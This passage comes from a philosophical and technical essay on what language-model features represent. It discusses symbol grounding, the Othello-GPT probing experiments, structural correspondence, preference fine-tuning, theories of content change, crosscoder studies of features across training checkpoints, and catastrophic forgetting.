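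In the first case, a secret treaty transfers Paris to Belgium and almost nobody hears about it. In the second, "Paris is in Belgium" becomes such a popular joke that it is now the commonest way to finish the sentence, although no one believes it. In the third, a false rumour convinces people that Paris has joined Belgium, but they haven't yet written much about it. Whether the feature is mistaken when it becomes active depends on what it represents:

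| | How people finish the sentence | What people believe | Where Paris is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret treaty | Correct | Correct | Mistaken |
| Popular joke | Mistaken | Correct | Correct |
| False rumour | Correct | Mistaken | Correct |

### From words to things

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked whether anyone could learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary alone, since every definition would lead only to more symbols. He called this the symbol grounding problem, and he had in mind programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) raise it again for language models, which work with lists of numbers, or vectors. They ask whether those vectors can be about anything outside language, regardless of how people interpret them. They don't claim that a model with such vectors would understand anything.

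The best-known illustration of the sceptical view is a 2020 thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two castaways on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the castaways itself. Its replies may be sensible, but it has never connected the signal "coconut" with coconuts. A model that learns only from text seems to be in the same position.

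Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that giving the octopus something besides signals may not help, because a link between a word and a picture connects one representation with another. They use *referential grounding* to mean a link between a representation and the thing itself. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would associate "coconut" with the look and weight of a coconut, but it would still be predicting the next item in a sequence that people had produced.

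The published version of the paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions for referential grounding. A state must stand in a suitable causal and informational relation to something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. (If Shea is right about learning with feedback, the history need not involve selection in the strict sense.)

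Text may satisfy the first condition. What Paris is like affects what people write about it, so the text carries some information about the city. Goldstein and Levinstein cite probes that read facts about the world from a model's activations as evidence that such information reaches its internal states. The model's connection to the city is indirect, but most people have also learned about enriched uranium only from what others told them. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) likewise treats a model's links to the world through other people's language as no different in kind from many of ours.

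Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, points out that people often write about things that are absent, past, merely possible or fictional, so words are poor signs that their referents are present. Text doesn't carry information in Dretske's (1981) sense, which requires a signal to give what it indicates a probability of 1. The first condition is plausible only with a weaker notion of information, and information in that weaker sense is easy to find, so whether a structure represents something depends mostly on the second condition.

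### What pre-training rewards

During pre-training, a model gets feedback only on its predictions of the next token. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that this prediction is the model's immediate, or *proximate*, function and that it is purely linguistic. They ask whether the model also acquires functions that involve the world.

In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory examines a simpler case, the word embedding, which is the list of numbers that stands for a word in a network. He applies a theory like Millikan's, on which content depends on the consumer, to one algorithm that produces embeddings. He concludes that an embedding describes facts about the contexts in which its word appears. He also classes embeddings as *pushmi-pullyu* representations, Millikan's term for representations that both describe a situation and direct a response to it.

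On this account, an embedding of "Paris" would be mistaken if it placed the word in contexts where it doesn't occur. The city's location would be irrelevant. Mallory also argues that transformations between embeddings correspond to transformations of their contents. The arithmetic that leads from "king" to "queen" would then be about the contexts in which these words occur, not monarchs.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, extends this kind of conclusion to whole language models. It argues that these models have trouble meeting the selection-history requirement, and that the features of a pre-trained model represent *co-occurrence statistics*, facts about which words appear together. On this view, the Paris feature would be mistaken after the popular joke but not after the secret treaty. A single passage in which "Europe"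 came next wouldn't make it mistaken, because a statistic can hold despite exceptions.

Even this verdict depends on which text the statistics describe. The table is based on the assumption that they describe how people write now. If they instead describe the training text, the joke is irrelevant because it came after that text, and the feature could be wrong only if training had failed to capture the text properly.

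Coelho Mollo and Millière think pre-training can sometimes do more. There are many ways to describe each situation, so a model can save a great deal of capacity by learning what the descriptions have in common. For example, if a body of text gives the capitals of 200 countries, each in the same 1,000 wordings, memorising every combination takes 200,000 entries. Learning the 200 pairs and the 1,000 wordings separately takes 1,200. They also cite work showing that reducing the prediction error is mathematically equivalent to compressing the text. Training should therefore favour states that track the situations the sentences describe.

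The calculation makes it likely that the many sentences about Paris and France share a state inside the model, but it doesn't show what that state represents. The 200 entries could record pairs of words, pairs that people believe belong together, or actual countries and capitals. If everyone who wrote about some country had been wrong about its capital, the most efficient model would have stored their mistake. The sentences directly reflect what their writers believed, so compression seems to favour the second column of the table at least as much as the third.

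Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to some domains, especially those with strict rules. Their main example is a model that learned a board game from lists of moves.

### Othello without a board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A player normally has to know what is on the board to know which moves are legal, and a single move can change many squares.

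In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far, without giving it the rules or a board. They trained one version on about 20 million games that a program had generated by choosing legal moves at random. Its top prediction was illegal about 0.01% of the time, compared with about 93% for an untrained network. When they removed from the training set every game that began with one particular opening move, the rate rose only to about 0.02%, so the model had not just memorised games.

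They next trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which test for a single direction, got at least 20% of the squares wrong. A probe with an extra layer got only 1.7% wrong. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on a network with random weights, which suggests that the probe was decoding the board from the trained model's activations rather than computing it.

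To test whether the model used the board state, the researchers altered its activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. The model's predictions then fit the altered board, as expected if it relied on the board state. It made about 0.1 wrong predictions per case, compared with about 2.7 when the activations were left alone. The method worked just as well for boards that no legal game can produce.

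In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found a simpler description by labelling each disc "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. With these labels, linear probes read more than 99% of squares correctly in the later layers. Coelho Mollo and Millière recount that changing the model's representation of a disc from "yours" to "mine", along one of the directions the probes had found, changed the predicted moves to fit the new board.

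This result also shows how the choice of label can make a representation look mistaken. The direction for "mine" corresponds to black discs on one turn and white discs on the next, so a researcher who had labelled it "black" would have judged it wrong on every second turn, even though the model was predicting legal moves throughout. Labelling it "mine" removes these apparent errors and explains why the predictions succeed.

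The Othello experiments favour Coelho Mollo and Millière over a simple version of the statistical view. The model can't have learned what usually follows the impossible boards, because no sequence of legal moves leads to them. Its states also can't represent what players believed, because a program chose the moves at random. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the states have the function of tracking the board, and that they misrepresent it when they don't match it.

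But an Othello board is unusually close to its text. The sequence of moves settles the position completely:

$$P(\text{board position} \mid \text{moves so far}) = 1$$

Someone who thinks that the model represents only text can therefore call the board position a complicated property of the sequence of moves. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a game has pieces and positions that are distinct from its notation. They may be right, but Othello has no equivalent of the secret treaty, because the position can't change while the moves stay the same. Text about Paris, however, never guarantees where Paris is, so success with Othello doesn't show that a model can represent cities.

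### When a match in structure counts

Studies of ordinary language models have found internal states arranged like things outside language. Abdou and colleagues reported in 2021 that the states for colour words are arranged somewhat like the colours themselves, with similar colours closer together. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found directions in activation space along which the states for historical events are in chronological order, and they found a similar pattern for places.

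Williams asks what more it would take for a match of this kind to give the states content. A *structural correspondence* assigns a thing $f(a)$ to each internal state $a$ so that relations carry over:

$$R(a, b) \text{ holds exactly when } S(f(a), f(b)) \text{ holds}$$

Here $R$ might be "is further along this direction than" and $S$ might be "happened later than". In a trained network the match is usually only approximate.

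Correspondences like this are easy to find. The distances between states in a frog's brain might match the distances between some asteroids, but the asteroids have nothing to do with how the frog catches flies. Language causes a more serious problem. "Red" probably shares more contexts with "orange" than with "green", so the pattern of words already resembles the pattern of colours, and a model might match the colours only because it matches the words.

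Williams argues that a correspondence gives states content only if the system *exploits* it, which involves two requirements. Later processing must be sensitive to the relation between the states, and the system's success must depend on how well that relation matches the world. In a rat's brain, for example, certain cells are each active in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places excite one another. In some models of route-planning, the rat uses these connections to find a short route. If the connections matched the surroundings badly, the rat would go the wrong way.

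Some evidence suggests that language models meet the first requirement. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), whose work Williams discusses, studied how models answer questions about capital cities. At certain layers, the model added a particular vector to its activations, which changed its answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector during other prompts, "China" became "Beijing" and "Somalia" became "Mogadishu". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, but the later layers seem to use a relation between states at least some of the time. The vector could stand for the relation between a country and its capital or for the relation between two words, so this result doesn't favour either side.

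The second requirement is harder to apply, because a model that only reads and writes text doesn't seem to perform tasks that involve cities. Williams imagines that Poland's capital moves from Warsaw to Kraków, but most people don't hear about it. If the model still answers "Warsaw", it has failed to name the capital but succeeded in predicting what people write. To decide which of these is the model's task, he follows Shea and looks at what stabilised the model's behaviour in training. Pre-training corrected unlikely continuations whether or not they were true, so the task of a purely pre-trained model is to produce likely text.

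A model's internal state could represent the world as a step towards predicting text. If a character in a story is bad at geography, the model might start from where Paris really is and then adjust its answer to suit the character. Its Paris feature could then represent the city's location, and would be mistaken if a secret treaty had given Paris to another country, even though the model as a whole was only predicting words. But the model might instead use the association between the words "Paris" and "France" directly.

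Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a model exploits the match between its activations and the world or the match between its activations and word statistics. The experiment uses cases where the two differ. For example, "Sydney" probably appears with "Australia" more often than "Canberra", the capital, does. Researchers could adjust the activations to match the real capitals more closely, and separately adjust them to match the word statistics more closely. Whichever change improves the model's performance more would indicate which match it exploits. They would measure performance by how well the model predicts text if it has had no preference fine-tuning, and by the truth of its answers if it has.

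Chen and colleagues ran about half of this experiment in 2023. They trained probes to read latitude and longitude from the activations of DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. When they pushed the activations away from a city's correct coordinates, the models became much worse at naming its country. Pushing them towards the correct coordinates helped only slightly.

This is better evidence than a successful probe. But Williams points out that Chen and colleagues scored the answers for factual accuracy, although neither model had received any feedback about truth. They also didn't compare the effect with that of disturbing the word statistics. The result fits the statistical view almost as well as it fits the view that the models represent locations.

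### Whose standards fine-tuning brings in

In preference fine-tuning, human raters compare a language model's answers to the same prompt. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict which answers the raters prefer, and its scores guide further training of the language model. Raters usually receive instructions to prefer answers that are helpful, harmless and honest.

Coelho Mollo and Millière consider fine-tuning on raters' preferences the most straightforward way for a model trained on text to acquire functions that involve the world. If raters prefer true answers, rewards depend partly on the facts, and states that help the model give true answers persist because they carry information about those facts. Williams agrees that this kind of fine-tuning gives a model tasks that involve truth. On their view, the secret treaty would make the Paris feature mistaken in a fine-tuned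 model, while the joke and the rumour would not. This holds even if the model is inaccurate.

The function could even be temporary. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 some colour names with their numerical codes, then a name without one. The model was fairly good at supplying the missing code. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the examples set a standard that depends on the colours, so the model briefly gains a function that involves the world, although its weights don't change. In support, they cite evidence that such models process examples in a way that resembles gradient descent. But the model receives no feedback on its answer, so if functions come from past success, this is a much weaker case than fine-tuning.

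*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues instead that fine-tuning redirects a model's representations towards human beliefs, which reach the model through text and people's judgements of its answers. If so, the false rumour would make the Paris feature mistaken, but the secret treaty would not.

This is attractive because the reward follows what raters believe even when they are wrong. If raters judge 1,000 factual answers and are right about 980 of them, truth and belief differ in the other 20, and all 20 favour belief. The exceptions among the cow photographs, by contrast, favoured cows.

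But the same reasoning applies to the photographs. If a labeller mistook a brown horse for a cow, the network learned from that mistake too. We would then have to say that the network represents whatever the labellers took to be a cow, and that a child who learns from her parents has a concept of whatever they take to be a bird. One way to avoid this conclusion is to say that raters reward what they believe as a means of rewarding what is true, much as Neander's frog responds to light as a means of responding to flies.

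Whether the facts help explain which answers raters prefer during fine-tuning probably depends on the subject. People believe that Paris is in France because it is, and anyone who checked would soon discover a mistake, so the fact helps explain why raters prefer the answer that states it. If all the raters share an error that nobody checks, only their belief explains their preference. Fine-tuning might therefore give some features content about the world and others content about opinion, even within the same model.

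Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, rejects both readings because he thinks a language model gets its connection to the world from its raters. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, so the world corrects frogs directly, while the model's training responds only to judgements about its language. Cojocariu adds that a child has seen, touched and followed cats before she learns the word "cat", so the word attaches to a connection she already has through experience. He thinks text can't supply such a connection.

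On his account, the Paris feature is presumably never mistaken about Paris. At most, it could fail to match how people use the words, and after the secret treaty, whoever relied on the answer would be the one mistaken. Coelho Mollo and Millière admit that depending completely on people makes this case substantially different from the biological one. They reply that how a state gets its content is a separate question from whether it has any, since a person who learned about uranium from a teacher can still think about uranium.

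That reply deals with borrowing better than with experience. But requiring experience would rule out much more than language models, including the synapse in Garson and Papineau's rat, which no one supposes experiences anything. Cojocariu can accept this result because he thinks animals are connected to the world without having representations at all. His objection is then to teleosemantics in general, and only partly to its use for language models.

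Adding pictures to training doesn't automatically provide better feedback, and neither does attaching a language model to a robot. CLIP, a 2021 model, learned to match images with their captions. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this training did not give it the function of representing the world correctly, because it rewarded only the right pairing. SayCan used a language model to break instructions such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot, but the robot's successes and failures never changed the language model's weights.

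Some newer robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, learn from images, language and records of movement together. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a blog post with the same title as their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training keeps some of these models' internal states because they help to choose actions that have the right effect on the world. Cojocariu's complaint about borrowed feedback has much less force where a dropped apple counts as a failure whatever anyone believes about it.

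The same post raises the possibility that the contents of a model's states don't match any human concept. In preference fine-tuning, the reward comes directly from the reward model's score, so a feature might track something that earns a high score but that we have no word for. For instance, a feature that seems to represent "Paris is in France" could respond to any statement that almost no rater would dispute. A researcher could easily check this by testing whether the feature is also active for "water is wet."

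## How content changes as learning continues

Learning usually continues after a structure has acquired its content. Dretske, for example, expected later experience to refine a child's concept of water. Such refinement raises a problem for any theory that derives content from training.

Suppose a three-year-old learns "horse" from a picture book that includes a zebra, and nobody tells her that the zebra is different. If the structure in her head represents what it developed to carry information about, its content is something like "horse or zebra", and she is right when she calls a zebra at the zoo a horse. Her parents then start to correct her, and after a few months the structure responds only to horses. Calling the same zebra a horse would now be a mistake. Training can also make a mistaken response correct, as when a structure represents only horses and later lessons reward the same response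 to zebras.

Neither case is contradictory, because each response has the content that the structure had at the time. But we would normally say that the child was wrong about zebras and then learned better. If the content of her structure changed, she was right both times and never corrected a mistake. A theory of gradual change must therefore distinguish a structure that is getting better at representing the same thing from one that has begun to represent something else.

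### When a new source takes over

Philosophers have discussed a similar problem about names. On the causal theory that Saul Kripke made popular, a name refers to whatever it named at the start of the chain of speakers who passed it on. Gareth Evans objected in *The Causal Theory of Names* (1973) that this gives the wrong answer for "Madagascar", which originally named part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood what he heard and applied the name to the island. He meant to use it as others did, so the chain leads back to the mainland, but the name now refers to the island.

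Evans proposed that a name refers to the *dominant source* of the information speakers associate with it. After generations of voyages and maps, nearly all the information people associated with "Madagascar" came from the island. Dominance depends on how much the information matters to speakers as well as how much of it there is.

He described the transition using identical twins. You have met a man a few times, and then his twin takes his place without your noticing. At first, most of what you know comes from the first man, so you mistake the twin for him. Then, for a while, neither man is the dominant source of what you know, and you have confused the two. If you get to know the second man well enough, your thoughts are eventually about him, and your remaining mistakes concern the past, such as when you first met him. On this account, content shifts gradually, and during the shift your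 thoughts aren't definitely about either twin.

Tyler Burge discussed a different kind of change in *Individualism and Self-Knowledge* (1988). In his example, a person is moved, without her knowledge, from Earth to a planet where the lakes contain XYZ instead of H₂O. At first, her word "water" still expresses her old concept, so she is mistaken when she applies it to XYZ. After she has lived there long enough, dealing with the liquid and talking to locals, she acquires a concept of XYZ. Philosophers call this *slow switching*. Burge does not say exactly how long it takes, and philosophers dispute what happens to the old concept. Burge later argued that memory can preserve it, so her thoughts about a lake from her childhood might still be about H₂O while her thoughts about the lake outside are about XYZ.

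### One concept for two things

Ruth Millikan treats a concept partly as an ability to recognise the same thing again, so that what someone learns about it on one occasion is useful on the next. *On Clear and Confused Ideas* (2000) considers what happens when this ability fails. A woman who mistakes two men for one stores what she learns about both together, and she may ask one of them to return a book she lent to the other. Her concept is *equivocal*, and there may be no fact about which man she is thinking of. The concept need not be in transition to a different content. She could stay confused for life, and she can't detect the confusion just by examining her own thoughts.

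Some mergers do no harm, though. Millikan also allows concepts of kinds, whose members are alike for a reason, so what we learn about one member tends to hold for the others. Someone who doesn't distinguish two species might have an equivocal concept of both, or a good concept of the wider kind that includes them.

The psychologist Susan Carey studied how children's concepts change, notably in *Conceptual Change in Childhood* (1985) and *The Origin of Concepts* (2009). Young children often deny that plants are alive, because they connect being alive with activity and movement. By about the age of ten, most group plants and animals together as living things, a change that Carey calls *coalescence*. The opposite change is *differentiation*, as when children learn to distinguish an object's weight from the density of its material. Young children don't clearly separate the two, and many think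 that a small enough piece of polystyrene weighs nothing.

Carey would say that such a child's concept is neither the adult concept of weight nor that of density, because it plays a role in the child's thinking that neither adult concept could play. The child's concept still has a settled content, though adults find it hard to express. On Carey's theory, a concept's content depends partly on its causal links to the world and partly on its place among other concepts. A major change happens when several concepts reorganise together, which can take years and doesn't depend on how often the child has encountered each thing.

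### A horse unit that meets zebras

These accounts give different answers about a simple network. Suppose engineers train it on 10,000 photographs of horses, along with photographs of other animals, which we can ignore. One unit comes to respond to horses, and later layers use it to produce a label. The engineers then train the network in three more stages, each with 10,000 photographs that carry this label. Zebras appear in 10% of these photographs in the first stage, 50% in the second and 90% in the third. Because horses and zebras share the label, the later layers use the unit in the same way throughout.

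Dretske's 1981 theory implies a sudden change. In the first mixed stage,

$$P(\text{horse} \mid r) = 0.9 \quad \text{and} \quad P(\text{horse or zebra} \mid r) = 1$$

where $r$ is the unit's response to a photograph with this label. The unit no longer carries the information that something is a horse, so its content becomes "horse or zebra" and stays the same when the proportion of zebras rises. (If Fodor is right about shrews, the content may have been that broad from the start.)

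To apply Evans's account, we need to know which animal is the dominant source. Of all the photographs since the beginning, 5% are of zebras after the first mixed stage, 20% after the second and 37.5% after the third. Horses are still more common at that point, and it would take another 12,500 photographs, 90% of them of zebras, to make the numbers equal.

It may not be right to count old and new photographs equally, because later training can overwrite the effects of earlier training. If each stage replaces half of what remained from before, the zebras' share $s$ after stage $k$ is

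$$s_k = \tfrac{1}{2}s_{k-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}p_k$$

where $p_k$ is their proportion in that stage. This gives 5%, 27.5% and about 59%, so that neither animal clearly dominates at the end. But gradient descent need not follow either count. If the unit already produced nearly the right output for zebras before it met any, their photographs leave little error and hardly change the weights. Zebras could then be 90% of the data while horses remained the main reason why the unit is as it is. The methods for tracing a state to its training examples could estimate this, though Evans's theory doesn't tell us whether to measure dominance by photographs or by their effects.

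| Account | After 10% zebras | After 50% | After 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske (1981) | Horse or zebra | Horse or zebra | Horse or zebra |
| Evans, counting all photographs equally | Horse | Horse | Horse |
| Evans, with half replaced each time | Horse | Horse | Unsettled |
| Burge | Horse | Unclear | Zebra, if the stage lasts long enough |
| Millikan, if these are two separate kinds | Horse, slightly confused | Equivocal | Mostly zebra, still confused |
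| Millikan, if the wider kind explains success | Wider kind | Wider kind | Wider kind |
| Carey | Undifferentiated category | Undifferentiated category | Undifferentiated category |

Burge's account is hard to apply because horses never disappear from the network's surroundings. A person who keeps her old concept can use it in her memories, but a single unit that responds the same way to horses and zebras has no obvious way to express two concepts. Carey's answer assumes that the rest of the network also treats the two animals alike. If other states began to distinguish between them, the unit's content might change even though its own responses stayed the same.

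It seems most plausible that the unit comes to represent both animals. A category can widen, and here the feedback rewards the same response to both. The name "Madagascar" can't refer to both the island and part of the mainland, so either one source determines its reference or the reference is unsettled. The unit's category would widen during the first mixed stage, as correct answers about zebras begin to help explain why the unit keeps its influence. This still happens at no exact moment, but it doesn't have to wait until zebras are in the majority. Evans's account would fit much better if the later layers used the unit to recognise one particular horse and another horse gradually took its place.

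### The same content in different cells

In the zebra example, the vehicle stays the same while its content may change. Learning can also preserve a content while moving it to a new vehicle. An observer who watched only the old vehicle might then mistakenly conclude that the brain or network had lost the content.

Something like this may happen in the brain, where neuroscientists call it *representational drift*. In *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex* (2021), Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues recorded single neurons in a part of the mouse brain that processes smells, and tested their responses to the same odours over several weeks. The neurons' activity distinguished the odours on any one day, but the patterns of activity changed over time, so a linear classifier trained on the first day's recordings performed close to chance after 32 days. Daily exposure to an odour slowed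 the drift, which sped up again once the exposure stopped.

If the content moved with the information, whatever reads these neurons must have adapted as they drifted. Otherwise, a pattern that meant one odour in the first week would be misread in the fifth. It is also possible, as the researchers suggested, that this region doesn't determine which odour the mouse perceives. Recordings of these neurons alone can't distinguish between these possibilities.

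### Matching features across checkpoints

Researchers can save all of a network's weights at every stage of training, but these checkpoints can still be hard to compare. As Barez and colleagues explain, two checkpoints may arrange their activations differently, so a direction that carries a feature at one need not carry it at another. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports a test of this on Pythia-70m, a small language model, between steps 3,000 and 143,000 of pre-training. The score was the share of the variation in a layer's activations that a reconstruction captured, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A reconstruction fitted to one checkpoint scored 0.91 there but −0.86 at the other. After the researchers rotated the whole space of activations to line up the checkpoints, the score rose to 0.73. Much of the apparent change was therefore a rotation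 of the whole space, which need not alter what any feature represents if the later layers change to match.

Separate sparse autoencoders for each checkpoint would be hard to match up, since the features they find also depend on their random starting points. A *crosscoder* avoids this by learning a single list of features for several checkpoints at once. Researchers run the same text through each checkpoint $c$ and collect its activations $h_c$. Leaving out constant terms, the crosscoder computes

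$$z = \sigma\Big(\sum_c E_c h_c\Big) \qquad \hat{h}_c = D_c z$$

Here $E_c$ and $D_c$ are tables of weights for checkpoint $c$, and $\sigma$ sets weak or negative values to zero. The list $z$ says how active each feature is for a piece of text, and all the checkpoints share it. Each checkpoint then has its own table $D_c$ for rebuilding its activations from that list. In one common version, training lowers

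$$\sum_c \lVert h_c - \hat{h}_c \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_c \sum_i z_i \lVert d_i^c \rVert$$

where $d_i^c$ is the direction for feature $i$ at checkpoint $c$. The two terms do the same work as in an ordinary sparse autoencoder. If a feature doesn't help to rebuild an early checkpoint, the second term shrinks its direction there towards zero.

The length of $d_i^c$ therefore indicates how strongly the feature is present at a checkpoint, and the angle between its directions at two checkpoints indicates how far it has turned. For example, a horse feature might have the direction $(1, 0)$ at one checkpoint and $(0.6, 0.8)$ at the next. It would be equally strong at both but turned by about 53 degrees.

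### When features form and how they turn

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*. They studied a middle layer of each model at 32 of its 154 published checkpoints, including all 20 from before step 10,000.

Some features were already present in the random starting weights and later decayed. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. Before then, the models mainly learned how often single tokens and pairs of tokens occur. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) also found thresholds in training time and model size at which features with recognisable meanings appear.

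Most of the new features lasted, appearing in more than 60% of the 32 chosen checkpoints. That is close to the maximum of 66% for a feature that forms at step 1,000, because 11 of the checkpoints come before that step.

For most features, the directions before and after step 1,000 were nearly at right angles, about as unrelated as two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions. This is weaker evidence that contents moved to new directions than it may appear, because a feature that barely existed before step 1,000 had hardly any direction to move from. After step 1,000, the features were clearly present and kept rotating more slowly, but their final directions still resembled the ones they had soon after forming. This later rotation is a better example of a feature keeping its content while its direction changes.

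Ge and colleagues tested whether the length of a feature's direction measures how strongly the feature is present. At each checkpoint, they trained probes to predict from the activations whether a given feature was active. The probes made fewer errors when the feature's direction was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87 between error and length. This supports using length as a measure of strength, but the test relies on the crosscoder to determine when each feature is active.

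They also looked at which features helped the smaller model choose the right verb in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns came first. Features that mark phrases like "near the desk", or the ends of such phrases, came later, and three of these alternated as the largest contributor. So the features that contribute most to a task can change while the model keeps performing it. Barez and colleagues draw the same conclusion from other studies, in which an algorithm persisted while the components carrying it out changed.

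### From word endings to grammar

The horse unit became broader, but nothing so far shows a feature doing so. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) report a change that looks more like this in *Crosscoding Through Time*. They trained crosscoders on sets of two or three checkpoints from three language models, each with about a billion weights, and used tests of subject-verb agreement to measure what each feature contributed.

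For each feature, they estimated how much less the model would favour the correct verb if the feature's activity were zero. They divided the size of this effect at one checkpoint by the sum of its sizes at all the checkpoints. The resulting shares add up to 1, apart from rounding. These are some of the results for Pythia-1B, after it had trained on 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens:

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
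|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The early features tend to detect particular strings, and the later ones detect grammatical groups. Accuracy on the agreement tests rose from about 50% at 128 million tokens to over 90% at 4 billion and then stayed level. The features kept changing after that, which the model's behaviour alone would not have revealed.

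In BLOOM, a multilingual model, some early features worked for only one language, such as a detector for main verbs in English. Others covered several languages, including one that responded to words for "boss" in English, French, Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi. The important features for different languages overlapped more after 341 billion training tokens than after 55 billion, though the model performed similarly at both points. Features for Hindi and Arabic overlapped less with those for the other languages, and most of the features Hindi shared with other languages were simple ones, such as punctuation detectors.

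Bayazit and colleagues labelled the features by hand from the passages that activated them most, which they acknowledge is partly subjective. They also estimated the effects from gradients instead of switching off every feature, so the shares aren't direct measurements of cause and effect.

These findings do not establish that any one structure broadened. Crosscoders were built to identify the same pattern of activity in different structures. A crosscoder gives each feature a single pattern of activity across the text and lets only the feature's direction and strength vary between checkpoints, so it tends to represent a change in one structure's responses as one feature replacing another. If the horse unit came to respond equally to zebras, the crosscoder would probably show the horse feature weakening and another feature, for horses and zebras, growing.

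The version used by Ge and colleagues is a little more flexible, because a feature counts as active at a checkpoint only if its activity multiplied by its strength passes a threshold. Suppose a feature's shared activity is 1 for horses and 0.6 for zebras, and the threshold is 0.5. At a strength of 0.7 the feature is active only for horses, but at a strength of 1 it is active for both. It can widen to include zebras, but it can't switch from responding mainly to horses to mainly to zebras. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) applies a similar method to the weights that turn a model's final activations into scores for the next token. Each token again has one fixed code for each feature, while the feature's direction and strength vary.

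Other researchers hold the direction fixed and measure how its activity changes. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses the same sparse autoencoder for every checkpoint and measures the change in a feature's average activity over a set of examples. *From Weights to Features* (2026) does something similar for a language model that learns several tasks one after another, but averages the size of the change on each example.

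The two measures can give different results for the horse unit. Suppose the test set is half horses and half zebras, and the unit's activity, which was 1 for horses and 0 for zebras, becomes 0.5 for both. Its average activity stays at 0.5, so the first measure is zero, but the second is 0.5. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* also tracks the proportion of examples on which a feature is active, which would rise from 50% to 100% here.

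A fixed direction is useful only if it still picks out the same vehicle. This may be a reasonable assumption after a short period of fine-tuning, but the rotation in Pythia-70m suggests that it would often fail over most of pre-training. During that time, a feature could seem to lose its content only because it had moved. A researcher who wants to know whether a content has changed or moved therefore probably needs both approaches.

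### What happens when a network forgets

Training a network on a second task often makes it much worse at the first, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) explains this in terms of individual features. It represents each feature by a vector $\phi_i$, whose direction and length describe how a layer encodes the feature, and uses a second vector, $r_i$, to model how later layers use it. New training can rotate $\phi_i$ or change its length, which can cause forgetting in two ways.

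The first is that the reader no longer matches the feature. If $\phi_i$ turns from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$ while $r_i$ stays at $(1, 0)$, the reader's output falls from 1 to 0. Adjusting the reader restores the lost performance if the feature doesn't overlap with others.

The second is that the feature itself becomes harder to recover, because it overlaps more with other features or fades relative to them. Masip and colleagues measure this by the feature's *allocated capacity*:

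$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i \cdot \phi_i)^2}{\sum_j (\phi_i \cdot \phi_j)^2}$$

The sum includes the feature itself, so $C_i$ is 1 if the feature overlaps with no others. Suppose a layer encodes two features as $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The first has a capacity of $1/1.36$, or about 0.74. If its encoding shrinks to $(0.1, 0)$ while the second stays the same, the first feature's capacity falls to about 0.03, and no later layer can fully undo the loss.

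Masip and colleagues analyzed forgetting in a simplified model where they knew all the features in advance. Gradient descent doesn't change the first task's features if the second task never activates them, but they can still fade if training also shrinks all weights slightly at each step. Forgetting should be worst when both tasks activate the same features but need them for conflicting answers. In simulations, features that were active in every task but useful in only one lost capacity and caused the most forgetting, and adding layers made this worse.

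They then trained an image network on five tasks in turn, each with two classes of picture, and used a crosscoder to follow the five most important features for each task. These features grew stronger while the network trained on their task and usually weakened afterwards. To check whether mismatched readers had caused the loss of accuracy, the researchers built new readers from the features' current directions. The new readers restored accuracy on the first task but helped only slightly on the others, so the weakening of the features seems to have been the main cause. The researchers call the result preliminary because it comes from one small experiment and depends on how well the crosscoder identified the features.

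A theory that bases content on history treats the two kinds of forgetting differently. When a reader no longer matches a feature, the feature still has the history that gave it its content, so we can say the network represents horses even though it cannot use that representation in its answers. When the feature has faded completely, no vehicle is left to carry the content, and later training that restores the old performance may have to build a new one.

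## Whether content survives when a structure is reused

In the zebra example, the photographs changed, but the later layers always used the horse unit in the same way. Training can also give an existing structure a new job. That is what *reuse* means here, whether or not the structure keeps the job it formed for.

Suppose a network processes pictures from a camera at a stable gate. One of its units responds to horses, and a later layer uses that unit to label the pictures. The owners then train a second output, which uses the same unit, to open the gate whenever a horse is waiting. The unit presumably still represents horses, because opening the gate is only useful if a horse is there.

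The owners might instead retrain the network to recognise delivery vans. If the unit then responds to vans and no longer to horses, new content has replaced the old.

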